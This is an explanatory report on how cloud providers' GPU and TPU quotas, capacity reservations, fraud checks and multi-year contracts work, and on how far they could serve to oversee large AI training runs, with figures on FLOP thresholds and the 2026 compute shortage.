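# Cloud quotas, tenant isolation and access limits on GPUs and TPUs as a way to govern large AI training runs

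## How AI chips are rented, and why limits on renting might limit training

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing hardware they operate, including chips for developers of AI models. Each provider decides who may rent, how many chips a customer may use at once, for how long, and how strictly to separate one customer's work from another's. Providers built these controls to prevent fraud, share out scarce hardware and protect customers from one another. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have also looked to them as a way to oversee the largest AI training runs. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 caps how much computing power foreign data centres may supply to certain companies without a licence.

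### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions, many done at once. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A computer that holds several accelerators is called a node, and many nodes linked together form a cluster.

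The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. It measures two things that are easy to confuse. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second: *It's All Training* (2026) gives the peak for Nvidia's H100, a GPU that analysts use as a yardstick, as 989.4 trillion. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP from start to finish, however long that takes. Multiplication connects the two:

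total FLOP = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, and it is often low. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a modest language model whose developers used up to 512 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs for about 23 days of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data. Pretraining took roughly 235,000 GPU-hours at an average of 65.5 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, or 21 per cent of peak. This amounts to 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and later phases brought the total to 5.7 × 10²². The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 175 times that total.

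At the other end of the scale, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need some 320 years to reach the EU's threshold and 16,000 years to match Grok 4, so developers use thousands of chips at once. The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It then used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. If all of those GPUs ran throughout, the second phase took about 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining, so counting only pretraining would miss most of the chip time.

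Thousands of chips also have to work in sync. In each step of training, every accelerator processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, a set of corrections to the model's internal numbers. The accelerators then combine their gradients before any of them can continue. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 nodes, each node with network links of 3.2 trillion bits per second, where one slow node stalls the entire job. Five hundred GPUs spread across many data centres are a poor substitute for five hundred on one fast network, so a customer planning a large run wants the network as much as the chips.

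### What a customer rents

The standard vocabulary comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its "infrastructure as a service" model, the customer gets processing, storage and networking and may run any software on them, while the provider controls the underlying hardware. The provider pools its machines among many customers and meters each customer's use. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on the provider's hardware, whether shared or dedicated. Tenant isolation is the technical separation that stops one tenant from reaching another's data, memory or network.

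A tenant can rent a single machine with a handful of accelerators for a few hours. For longer or larger jobs, it can buy a reservation, which sets aside specified capacity for a set period. The biggest developers rent dedicated clusters, often for years. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year.

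People who rent accelerators now run into limits, although Mell and Grance observed that cloud resources "often appear to be unlimited" to renters. A quota is the most of a resource an account may use at one time. Capacity is the hardware physically free in a given place at that time. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* explains that Azure checks the two separately, so a request within quota still fails when the region has no free machines.

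A limit of this kind restricts the number of accelerators, the first term in the multiplication above, whereas a legal threshold such as the EU's applies to total compute. A customer held to fewer chips could in principle run them for longer. But Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer does better to start later. On H100s at 30 per cent utilisation, a run that must reach 10²⁵ FLOP within nine months needs about 1,400 chips, and one the size of Grok 4's needs about 71,000.

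A customer who cannot get that many chips cannot do the run, at least with that hardware. This is the simplest reason to think that limits on renting might limit training. But a quota applies to an account at one provider, so this reasoning holds only if the customer cannot get more chips elsewhere.

### The case for governing computing power

Compute governance is the use of control over computing hardware to observe, direct or restrict AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it. The paper compares computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs a developer needs, by how easy each is to detect, withhold and measure, and by how few suppliers it has. It rates computing power high on all four criteria and none of the other inputs high on any.

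Large clusters of AI chips are easy to detect because they use so much power. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Access can be withheld because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and because a chip running one customer's job is unavailable for another's. Algorithms can't be controlled this way once someone has published them. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Computing power can be measured by counting chips whose specifications are known. The supply chain is also concentrated, since TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

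Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's most advanced AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so no outside provider controls their access to those chips.

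Detection is the weakest of the four properties when the aim is to find individual training runs rather than data centres. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days for the original. Spread over a month, such a run would now use about 4 per cent of one site's capacity. A satellite can find the site but cannot show whose model is training inside. Sastry and colleagues concede that this would take monitoring and reporting by the data centre's owner, so detecting runs on rented chips would depend on the cloud provider.

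A limit on large training runs would also miss some dangers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for any given ability. Developers now get part of their progress from inference (running a finished model), by letting the model work longer on each problem. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could spot misuse of inference from unusual patterns of use, and doubts that it would stand out.

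These objections narrow the uses of compute governance but don't rule it out. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the newest models still need more hardware than all but a few can assemble, even as last year's abilities get cheaper. Compute governance is a plausible tool for risks that appear first in a few very large models, but it is close to useless for risks that a small model can pose.

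### Four roles for cloud providers

The idea of giving cloud providers a formal role in governing AI training comes mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which treats them as regulated intermediaries, like banks and airlines. Governments already require banks to verify customers, keep records and stop illicit transfers, and require airlines to check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. Only a few cloud providers can host a frontier training run, far fewer than there are banks, so a regulator would have few companies to oversee. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers and judge how feasible each was with the technology of 2024.

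| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, data and hardware from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded, persistent attackers |
| Record keeper | Keep high-level records of who used how much computing power | High: providers already collect such records, for billing among other things |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how many operations the work consumes | Likely for large workloads; impossible for details of code or training data unless the provider inspects them |
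| Enforcer | Restrict or withdraw access when a customer breaks the rules | High for whole accounts; impossible for a particular model unless the provider inspects code or data |

Cloud providers keep records as a by-product of running their business, and verification means using those records to check what customers say. Suppose a developer has to report any training run above a threshold and tells the provider that it used the rented chips for several small models. The provider can compare that account with the actual pattern of use and report a mismatch to the regulator. It can do so without reading the customer's code, since billing data and basic technical data are probably enough to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate the total computing power used. The same data will not show what the developer trained the model on, or whether it ran the safety tests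 it promised.

Heim and colleagues anticipated that a company with its own data centres could avoid customer checks by calling its training "internal". They want the duties to cover internal use too, which is sensible but would require a company to verify itself and, if necessary, cut off its own access. Developers could also divide their work among several providers, so the proposal calls for common reporting standards across them. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that providers' existing data cover the core indicators a regulator would need, but that each provider still has data only on the computing it supplies, and none has any record of privately owned hardware.

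Heim and colleagues said they were offering a concept, not a policy ready for use. They based their American case study on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and directed providers to identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Rationing, security and regulation

Controls on access to chips can serve three purposes. Commercial rationing divides hardware among paying customers and keeps the service running. Security protects the provider and its tenants from intruders, fraudsters and each other. Public regulation protects people who have no contract with the provider, by limiting or revealing what customers build.

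Nearly all the controls in use today exist for rationing and security. Google Cloud says it uses quotas to keep access fair among users and prevent overload. AWS's guidance page *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* says quotas stop customers from accidentally taking more than they need and protect services from abuse. None of these reasons concerns what a customer trains. It is unclear how well such controls could also serve public regulation, and the answer differs from one control to the next.

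Account suspension could easily be used to enforce limits on training, since the machines stop in the same way whether the reason is an unpaid bill or a missing licence. Quotas are poorly suited to this purpose because providers set them for commercial reasons. Google Cloud weighs requests for a higher quota partly on how long the customer has been with it and whether hardware is available, and it may ask for payment in advance. Those are reasonable tests of whether a customer will pay and whether the provider can deliver. But an established developer with a lot of money passes them easily, and it is also the customer most likely to be planning a run that a regulator would want to know about.

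## Setting and enforcing a quota on GPUs and TPUs

A quota takes effect when a customer tries to start a machine. Cloud customers usually rent accelerators inside virtual machines, which behave like separate computers even when several share one physical computer. For example, a customer who wants eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs from AWS requests a machine type called p6-b200.48xlarge in a particular region (a geographical area where AWS has data centres). AWS then checks whether the account is allowed to have the machine and whether one is free.

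### From launch request to running machine

AWS sets a separate quota for each account, in each region, for each group of related machine types. Its most powerful Nvidia machines belong to the P family. AWS doesn't count the GPUs in them. It counts vCPUs, or virtual processors, which are shares of the ordinary processors that sit beside the GPUs and feed them data. The check is a single sum:

vCPUs already running in the family + vCPUs requested ≤ quota

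A p6-b200.48xlarge counts as 192 vCPUs, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. An account with a P quota of 64 vCPUs can't start one, although it could start four p5.4xlarge machines, which have one H100 and 16 vCPUs each. With a quota of 192, the account could run only one of these eight-GPU B200 machines at a time.

If the sum exceeds the limit, the launch fails and the customer gets an error message. Microsoft's *QuotaExceeded error when scaling virtual machine scale sets* reproduces one from the company's Azure cloud. The customer had a limit of 100 processor cores in the West US region, was using 56 and requested 56 more. The message gives the new limit the customer would need, 112.

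Azure sets one quota for each family of machines and another for all the vCPUs a customer uses in the region, and a launch has to fit within both. Google Cloud sets a quota for each GPU model in each region, and gives new accounts a further limit on GPUs of all kinds across all regions. Whichever limit leaves less room applies. In Google's example, which uses CPUs, a customer with room for 48 more in one region but only 32 more across all regions can start 32.

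The clouds also differ on what counts as "already running". AWS ignores stopped machines but counts idle capacity that the customer has reserved. Azure counts a machine until the customer deletes it, even if it is shut down, according to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*. A customer with many stopped machines could therefore be well within its limit on AWS but over it on Azure.

Azure also bars some types of subscription from some families of machines, in all or part of a region, however much quota the customer has. These restrictions are easy to mistake for quotas. Trial and student subscriptions face the most restrictions and large corporate agreements the fewest. Microsoft uses them to divide capacity among its tiers of customers, and its engineers review requests for exceptions by hand, with no promised deadline. This is an interesting precedent for a regulator, because a major cloud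 already withholds particular hardware from whole classes of customer, automatically and before anything starts. The classes are commercial, but the same mechanism could work with other kinds of classes.

### A quota is permission, and capacity is hardware

Even a request that passes all these checks can fail if no machine is available. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)* calls a quota "a credit limit, not a capacity guarantee", and an Azure customer with unused quota gets an AllocationFailed error when the data centre is full. Google Cloud divides its regions into zones and recommends that customers try another zone if one is full.

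Because a quota is only permission to use chips, it is a poor guide to how much computing power a customer has. A provider can grant more quota than it has chips, assuming that customers won't all use their full allowance at once, and a customer may hold a large quota for years and never use it. A regulator who added up all of a provider's quotas could get a total far above the number of chips the provider has, so records of actual use would be much more informative.

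Quotas don't limit how long a customer keeps the machines, but some managed services do. In these services, the provider runs the training software as well as the hardware. The edition of Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* for Azure's Chinese regions gives a maximum of 21 days for a job and 100 machines for a cluster that uses the fastest type of network. Customers can apply for exceptions. They can also get around the 21-day limit by saving a half-trained model and continuing in a new job, or by renting plain virtual machines and installing their own software.

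A quota is also badly suited to stopping a run that has already begun, because the check happens at launch. Google Cloud lets customers lower their own quotas to control spending, while Azure's quota API rejects reductions, according to Microsoft. To halt a run in progress, a provider would have to shut down the machines or suspend the account.

### What each cloud counts

Counting vCPUs is simple for AWS. It used to count machines, and AWS (2020) said the change would make limits easier to manage because customers could switch between large and small machines under one quota. But vCPU counts are a poor measure of AI computing power. A quota of 192 vCPUs for P instances allows two machines with eight A100s each, twelve with one H100 each, or one with eight B200s. The eight B200s can do more than three times as much arithmetic per second as the sixteen A100s. If AWS leaves a quota unchanged,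 it therefore allows more training with each generation of chips.

Google's method is closer to what a regulator would want because it counts chips of a specific model. A quota of 100 H100s in a named region converts directly into a peak computing speed, since the peak speed of one H100 is public.

Reaching the EU's threshold in nine months takes about 1,400 H100s. On AWS, that means 175 eight-GPU machines with 192 vCPUs each, which need a P quota of 33,600 vCPUs in a single region, a figure no customer would reach by accident.

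### Where customers start

The usual starting quota for GPUs is zero. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in its European Sovereign Cloud edition, lists a default of 0 vCPUs for the P family, for the less powerful G family of GPU machines and for machines with Trainium, AWS's own AI chip. The default for ordinary machines is 5 vCPUs. AWS lists the same figures for its Chinese regions. *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a post on AWS's support forum, reports the same limit of zero on a request for one small machine, a few hours after the customer opened an account. Defaults were once more generous. Cloudsoft's *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits*, an undated post by a consultancy, gives 128 vCPUs for the P family. Azure Machine Learning starts customers with 24 to 300 ordinary cores, depending on subscription type, and no GPU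 cores.

Google's TPUs are an exception. In February 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU quotas* listed a default quota of 512 v6e TPU cores per project (the container for a customer's machines and settings) in each zone where that chip was available. The default was 1,536 cores for preemptible use, in which customers rent spare hardware cheaply but Google may take it back at short notice. A v6e chip has one core and is nearly as fast as an H100, so the default preemptible quota in one zone was, in theory, just about enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months.

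Not everyone with a credit card could have done such a run. Google would have needed 1,536 spare chips in the same zone and no better-paying customer for them until the run was over, and free-trial accounts may get less than the default quota. But the example shows that Google did not choose its defaults with training thresholds in mind. The limits may also have changed since February. By August 2026 Google Cloud was counting TPUs in chips per region rather than cores per zone, and the newer documentation gives no default amounts.

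| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | vCPUs in a family of machines | Chips of a given model | vCPUs in a family, and in total |
| Applies to | One account in one region | One project in one region, plus a worldwide GPU limit for new accounts | One subscription in one region |
| Usual starting point | 0 for GPUs and Trainium | Varies by project; 512 on-demand v6e TPU cores per zone in February 2026 | 0 for GPUs in Azure Machine Learning |
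| Who decides on increases | Software for many small requests, staff for larger ones | Software for most requests, staff for some | A first decision within minutes, then a support engineer if the customer persists |

### The newest GPUs have no standard quota at Google

Google Cloud offers a standard quota for the H100 and older GPUs that lets customers start machines on demand, pay only while they run and stop them at any time. For the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300, customers can get only a preemptible quota or a committed quota, which covers hardware they have contracted to pay for over a set period.

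Google does not rent B200s on ordinary on-demand terms to anyone, whatever the account's history. A developer that needs the newest GPUs for months without interruption has to make a commitment in advance. Google requires the developer to have enough committed quota before the purchase, but this is close to a formality, because Google has little reason to refuse the quota once it has decided to sell a long contract.

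Purchase commitments can help oversight because a developer that commits to thousands of GPUs tells the provider what it wants well before training starts, and the provider has strong reasons to find out whether the buyer can pay. But a rule that worked only through on-demand quotas would miss the hardware best suited to the largest runs. Customers who make no commitment can also still use preemptible capacity if they can tolerate interruptions.

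Google treats the H100 and H200 differently, although they have the same peak speed and the H200 just has more memory. If Google wanted to keep fast chips away from unknown customers, it would apply the same rules to both. More likely, it keeps its newer machines for customers who promise to pay for them.

### Asking for a larger quota

Google Cloud's instructions use the example of a customer who wants 100 H100s in Iowa. Someone with the right administrative role selects the GPU model and region, enters 100 as the new quota, gives a contact address and writes a justification. Software evaluates most requests, and some go to staff, who can take unusual circumstances into account. Google Cloud keeps the criteria secret, partly so that customers can't game them. The customer gets the decision by email.

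Google has published the thresholds below which it automatically approves requests for more TPU quota. In February 2026 the threshold for the v6e was zero in every zone, so Google reviewed every request to go above the default. For preemptible use of the older and much slower v5e, the threshold ranged from 576 cores in one zone to 4,032 in a zone in the Netherlands. A customer in the Dutch zone could go from the default of 1,536 cores to almost 4,032 without any review. Such large differences for the same chip suggest that the thresholds depend on how much hardware Google has to spare in each zone, rather than on the danger of what someone might train, which is the same everywhere.

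AWS likewise approves many small increases automatically and sends larger ones to staff. Customers can switch on a feature that requests an increase automatically once they have used 80 per cent of a quota. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* warns that these requests may face stricter criteria and that AWS does not give detailed reasons for refusing them. A customer who is refused can then apply manually, and staff may approve the same increase. AWS may also grant only part of a request, and an approved increase can take a couple of days to take effect.

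AWS raises on-demand quotas automatically as an account's use increases, and Google says that a customer's quotas may rise over time in the same way. Microsoft recommends that customers ask for 10 to 20 per cent more at a time, because modest requests have a better chance of approval. At 20 per cent a time, a quota doubles in four requests. Gradual increases are fine if the purpose is to spare a growing business from sudden failures, but a reviewer who wanted to notice an approaching training run would have to look at the account's whole history, since each increase might look unremarkable.

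Providers mostly ask customers about machines. AWS asks which machine types the customer intends to use and whether they will all run at once or one after another. To raise the limit on the total number of machines in Azure Machine Learning, a customer must give a "business justification". Microsoft asks for much more detail from customers who want to serve a finished model to many users, so that it can work out how much hardware to provide. They must describe the workload (text or images, for example) and state the expected number of requests per second, the acceptable delay, the schedule and whether their budget covers the cost.

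None of these forms includes questions about the size of the model the customer plans to train, the amount of computation the training will take or the safety tests that will follow. A provider could add such questions with very little effort, since it already has a form and a reviewer and can refuse requests. Checking the answers would be harder, because the provider has no activity to compare them with when the customer makes the request.

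### Designed to catch fraud

Providers' losses to fraud help explain the zero defaults and the reviews. GPUs are expensive by the hour, and a thief who breaks into a cloud account can use them to mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. Cloudsoft gives that as a reason to keep limits low. Microsoft lists "budget overruns due to fraud" and demand that exceeds its capacity among the things its quotas prevent.

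Microsoft is unusually open about this. Its *Capacity limits in Azure Lab Services*, which covers a service for setting up virtual classrooms, describes the request for a higher limit as a checkpoint against fraud and against sudden large deployments that the customer did not intend. A few types of subscription that fraudsters favour start with no cores, not even ordinary ones.

A fraud check looks for a new account, a payment method that may be stolen and sudden demand for GPUs, so an established AI developer passes it easily. The check still has some value to a regulator, because customers need some continuing relationship with the provider before they can rent at scale, which makes it harder to assemble a cluster from throwaway accounts.

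### One customer can hold many quotas

A quota applies to a single account, project or subscription, but a customer can have many of these. AWS lets a company group its accounts into an "organization", which is limited to ten accounts by default, and will raise the limit to as many as 50,000 for customers that qualify. Microsoft doesn't limit how many subscriptions a company can have. Google limits the number of projects. When a customer requests more, it considers their history, the intended use and any past penalties for abuse, according to Google Cloud's *Project quota requests*.

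Separate quotas in each region multiply the total again. Suppose a company has ten AWS accounts, each with a P quota of 192 in each of two regions. Each quota allows one B200 machine, so together they allow twenty, with 160 GPUs. At launch, AWS checks each request only against the quota of the account that made it.

Using many accounts has drawbacks, however. Since GPU quotas usually start at zero, each account has to obtain its own increase in each region, which means twenty applications for twenty machines. The machines are also less useful for a large training run, which needs all its chips on one fast network. Machines in different regions are much too far apart for that, and a customer who obtains them through separate accounts has no assurance that they will be close together even within one region. Many small quotas are therefore more practical for many small jobs than for one huge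 one. A developer can still spread its experiments and inference across accounts and keep its best-connected cluster for the main run.

Providers could count each customer's use as a whole. Google Cloud already has quotas that apply to an entire organisation, although only a few of its products support increases at that level. Its console can also show an organisation's total use across its projects. Azure has "quota groups", which let a large customer pool its quota and move it between subscriptions, but Azure still enforces each subscription's limit separately. Microsoft introduced the groups so that customers would not have to file a support request for every transfer.

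A limit on the whole customer would thus require a modest extension of existing software, at least for accounts that the customer has openly linked. It would not cover a second company with its own accounts and the same owner, unless the provider had found out who owned both.

### Small customers get refused

Public complaints about GPU quotas tend to come from people who want very few GPUs. Tim (2025), in *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, described a week of failed attempts to get ten GPUs from Azure, a mix of T4s (a small, old model) and A100s, in three American regions. The automated system rejected the requests, and support closed the tickets within minutes without explanation. A Microsoft moderator blamed high demand and shortages, advised asking one to three months ahead, and suggested that an Enterprise Agreement would improve the chances of approval.

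A Google forum user, miend, wanted to try out a GPU machine briefly but was automatically refused any quota above zero, despite years of billing history (*GPU Quota increase beyond 0*). Google's sales staff said they couldn't help because the project was personal and did not belong to an organisation.

Sometimes the provider's own staff seem unsure of the rules. In *Request GPU Startup classification + GPU quota for Azure ML training*, Onyango (2026) describes training image-recognition models for shops under Microsoft's programme for startups and seeing no GPU machines in the list of quotas. One moderator replied that Microsoft first had to tag the subscription as a "GPU Startup". Two weeks later, another moderator relayed the support team's answer that startup subscriptions were already eligible and that an ordinary request should be enough.

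These individual complaints can't show how often providers refuse small customers, because people who get their quota without trouble don't write to forums about it. They do show the reasons for the refusals, which were a shortage of hardware and the lack of a business relationship. Nobody told Tim or miend that ten GPUs, or one, posed a risk to the public. A large developer would probably never submit the standard form, because Microsoft tells customers with large-scale needs to contact Azure support.

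## Allocating large clusters when capacity is short

A developer that wants thousands of accelerators usually has more trouble finding unclaimed machines than getting past the quota. The provider will raise the quota for a buyer it wants, and some ways of buying capacity bypass the on-demand quota altogether.

### Five ways to rent the same chip

A customer who rents on demand asks for machines to use immediately, keeps them as long as it likes and pays by the hour. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU consumption options*, in May 2025 Google promised not to take on-demand TPUs back from a customer who was using them, but did not promise that any would be available.

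Spot capacity is cheap, but the provider can reclaim it while a job is running. Google sets no limit on how long a spot machine may run, and suggests spot TPUs for pretraining if the job can tolerate interruptions. A developer can make a job tolerate them by saving the model often and restarting from the last copy. But when thousands of chips work in step, losing a few stops the rest, and in a shortage there is little spare hardware available.

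Google's "flex-start" option lets a customer request TPUs for a fixed period of up to seven days without booking ahead. Google supplies them from a dedicated pool, so the customer is more likely to get them than with an on-demand request. A week is enough for experiments and for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a narrower task. For long training jobs, Google recommends reservations, which customers arrange through its sales staff and which commit them to paying for a set period.

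| Method | What the customer gets | Who decides | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | Machines now, for as long as the customer wants, if any are free | Software, in order of request | Whoever asks later |
| Spot | Cheap machines that the provider can take back | Software, depending on what is spare | The spot customer, once the provider needs the machines |
| Flex-start (Google) | TPUs for up to seven days | Software, as chips in a separate pool come free | On-demand customers, who can't use that pool |
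| Capacity Block (AWS) | Up to 64 machines on fixed dates | The first customer to buy the dates on offer | Anyone who wants the same machines on those dates |
| Multi-year contract | A large cluster, or much of a data centre | Sales staff and executives | Everyone who might have rented those chips for years |

### Booking a cluster on AWS

AWS sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. A customer looks up which dates are available for a type of machine and buys a block that starts from 30 minutes to eight weeks later. The customer can't cancel the block, move it or split it. On the last day AWS begins shutting down the machines at 11:00 UTC, half an hour before the block ends.

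Each block can contain up to 64 machines, though not for every machine type in every region, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. A block of 64 machines with eight B200s each has 512 GPUs, which AWS places close together on a fast network. A customer can hold several blocks, up to a total of 256 machines, or 2,048 GPUs. As of February 2025, a block could last up to six months, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available* (2025). Using 2,048 B200s for six months would provide enough compute for a training run above the EU's threshold. But AWS promises close placement only within a block, so a customer with four blocks can't count on joining them into one fast cluster.

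Machines in a Capacity Block don't count against an account's on-demand quota. A regulator who relied on vCPU quotas to limit training would therefore miss 2,048 of AWS's best GPUs.

The limit of 256 machines is more useful for oversight in one respect. It covers all the accounts in a company's AWS organisation on any given date, so a company can't multiply it by opening more accounts, as it can with vCPU quotas. AWS can evidently enforce a limit on a whole customer. However, the limit counts machines, not computing power, so a machine with one H100 uses as much of the allowance as a machine with eight B300s.

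AWS recommends Capacity Blocks for work that lasts days or weeks. Maguire (2026) reported in *AWS Boosts Prices on High-End GPU Capacity Blocks* that AWS raised the price of blocks of high-end GPUs in January 2026. Developers of the largest models need far more than 2,048 GPUs and get them through long contracts.

### Contracts that run into the 2030s

Anthropic's contracts are unusually well documented because it had to describe them to investors when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. By the end of September, it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This includes at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by May 2033. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s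 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it can leave either contract early only if the provider fails to deliver or commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

Its contract with SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that supplies it with Nvidia GPUs, is easier to end. The contract is worth up to $120.5 billion and runs into 2029, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

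Anthropic says it bought much of its current capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Such early purchases give the provider little warning of a specific training run, because the contract is not for any particular model and the developer may not yet know what it will train. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic buys more computing power at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit. It treats its computing power as one pool for training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

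The length of these contracts also affects when a government could act. If it wanted providers to attach safety conditions to the sale of large clusters, much of the capacity for the next few years would already be under contract on other terms. The government would have to change existing agreements, by law if necessary, or wait for the next round of contracts.

### The shortage of 2026

The three biggest cloud companies were all short of capacity by early 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the constraints to ease in the second half of that year, according to IT Brew's *Cloud giants continue to struggle with capacity constraints* (2025). The constraints did not ease, and in July 2026 Jassy told investors that Amazon would be unable to meet all of its 2026 demand even with $220 billion of capital spending, and that he expected the same in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon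 Q2 Earnings*.

Three months later, Jassy said that AWS's capacity for 2027 was "largely sold out", along with a good part of 2028. CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* adds that AWS always keeps some capacity for on-demand use and for its own AI services, but that "all the big chunks" have gone. A customer may still be able to rent one machine from AWS for an afternoon in 2027, but one who needs 20,000 GPUs on one network and has not yet signed for them probably won't get them.

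Jassy has a reason to stress demand, since investors doubt Amazon's spending, but rental prices also suggest that demand is strong. Between January and late October 2026, the price of renting an H200 rose by 160 per cent, a B200 by 120 per cent and an H100 by 35 per cent, according to figures from the data firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip that would normally get cheaper every year, cost more to rent than in January.

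Terms have become stricter too. Late in 2025 CoreWeave began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one, and raised its prices by more than 20 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. By October 2026, cloud providers often wanted as much as 30 per cent upfront, and some asked startups to find a guarantor who would pay if they couldn't, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

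These terms are hardest on customers who need a cluster briefly. The same article describes a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator that needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 since October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, 120 H100s cost about $790,000 for two months and $14 million for three years. A 30 per cent deposit on the three-year contract would be over $4 million, more than five times the cost of the run. Long contracts usually have lower hourly prices, but even if the three-year contract were half the price, the deposit would be more than twice the $790,000.

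### Anthropic's search for more

Even the largest customers have not always been able to buy enough capacity. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. The report relied on accounts of a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, and S2P Mag's *Anthropic* traces those accounts to the Wall Street Journal.

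Anthropic is clearly short of computing power, as its published prospectus says it consistently has been. It is much less certain that the cloud companies are limiting supply to hold back a rival. The prospectus calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models. But Amazon holds roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic and Google at least 6.6 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, so both profit when it grows. Amazon and Microsoft also have backlogs of orders, which would be enough to explain the difficulty. Meta considered supplying chips to Anthropic and decided against it for now, which is more suggestive of rivalry, although its reasons are not public and it needs chips itself.

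Anthropic responded by signing with "neoclouds", younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and working with former cryptocurrency miners that already had land and electricity. It had wanted large sites but became willing to consider data centres as small as 50 megawatts, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. People with knowledge of its plans expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and said it aimed to double that in 2027.

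This is a fairly direct test of whether limits at the big clouds would limit a large developer. The three biggest providers together could not supply all the computing Anthropic wanted, but it still found ways to keep growing quickly. A legal limit that bound every supplier would differ from a shortage, but one that applied only to the largest clouds would lead a determined, well-funded developer to do the same, spreading its computing across more companies, some of them new to the business.

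### What the rationing selects for

Besides price, a seller of scarce chips considers how long a customer will keep paying and how certain the payment is. Amazon has more than $225 billion in future commitments for its Trainium chips, including agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud is nearly sold out through 2027*. A startup with the same immediate need but no record of revenue can offer much less assurance that it will keep paying.

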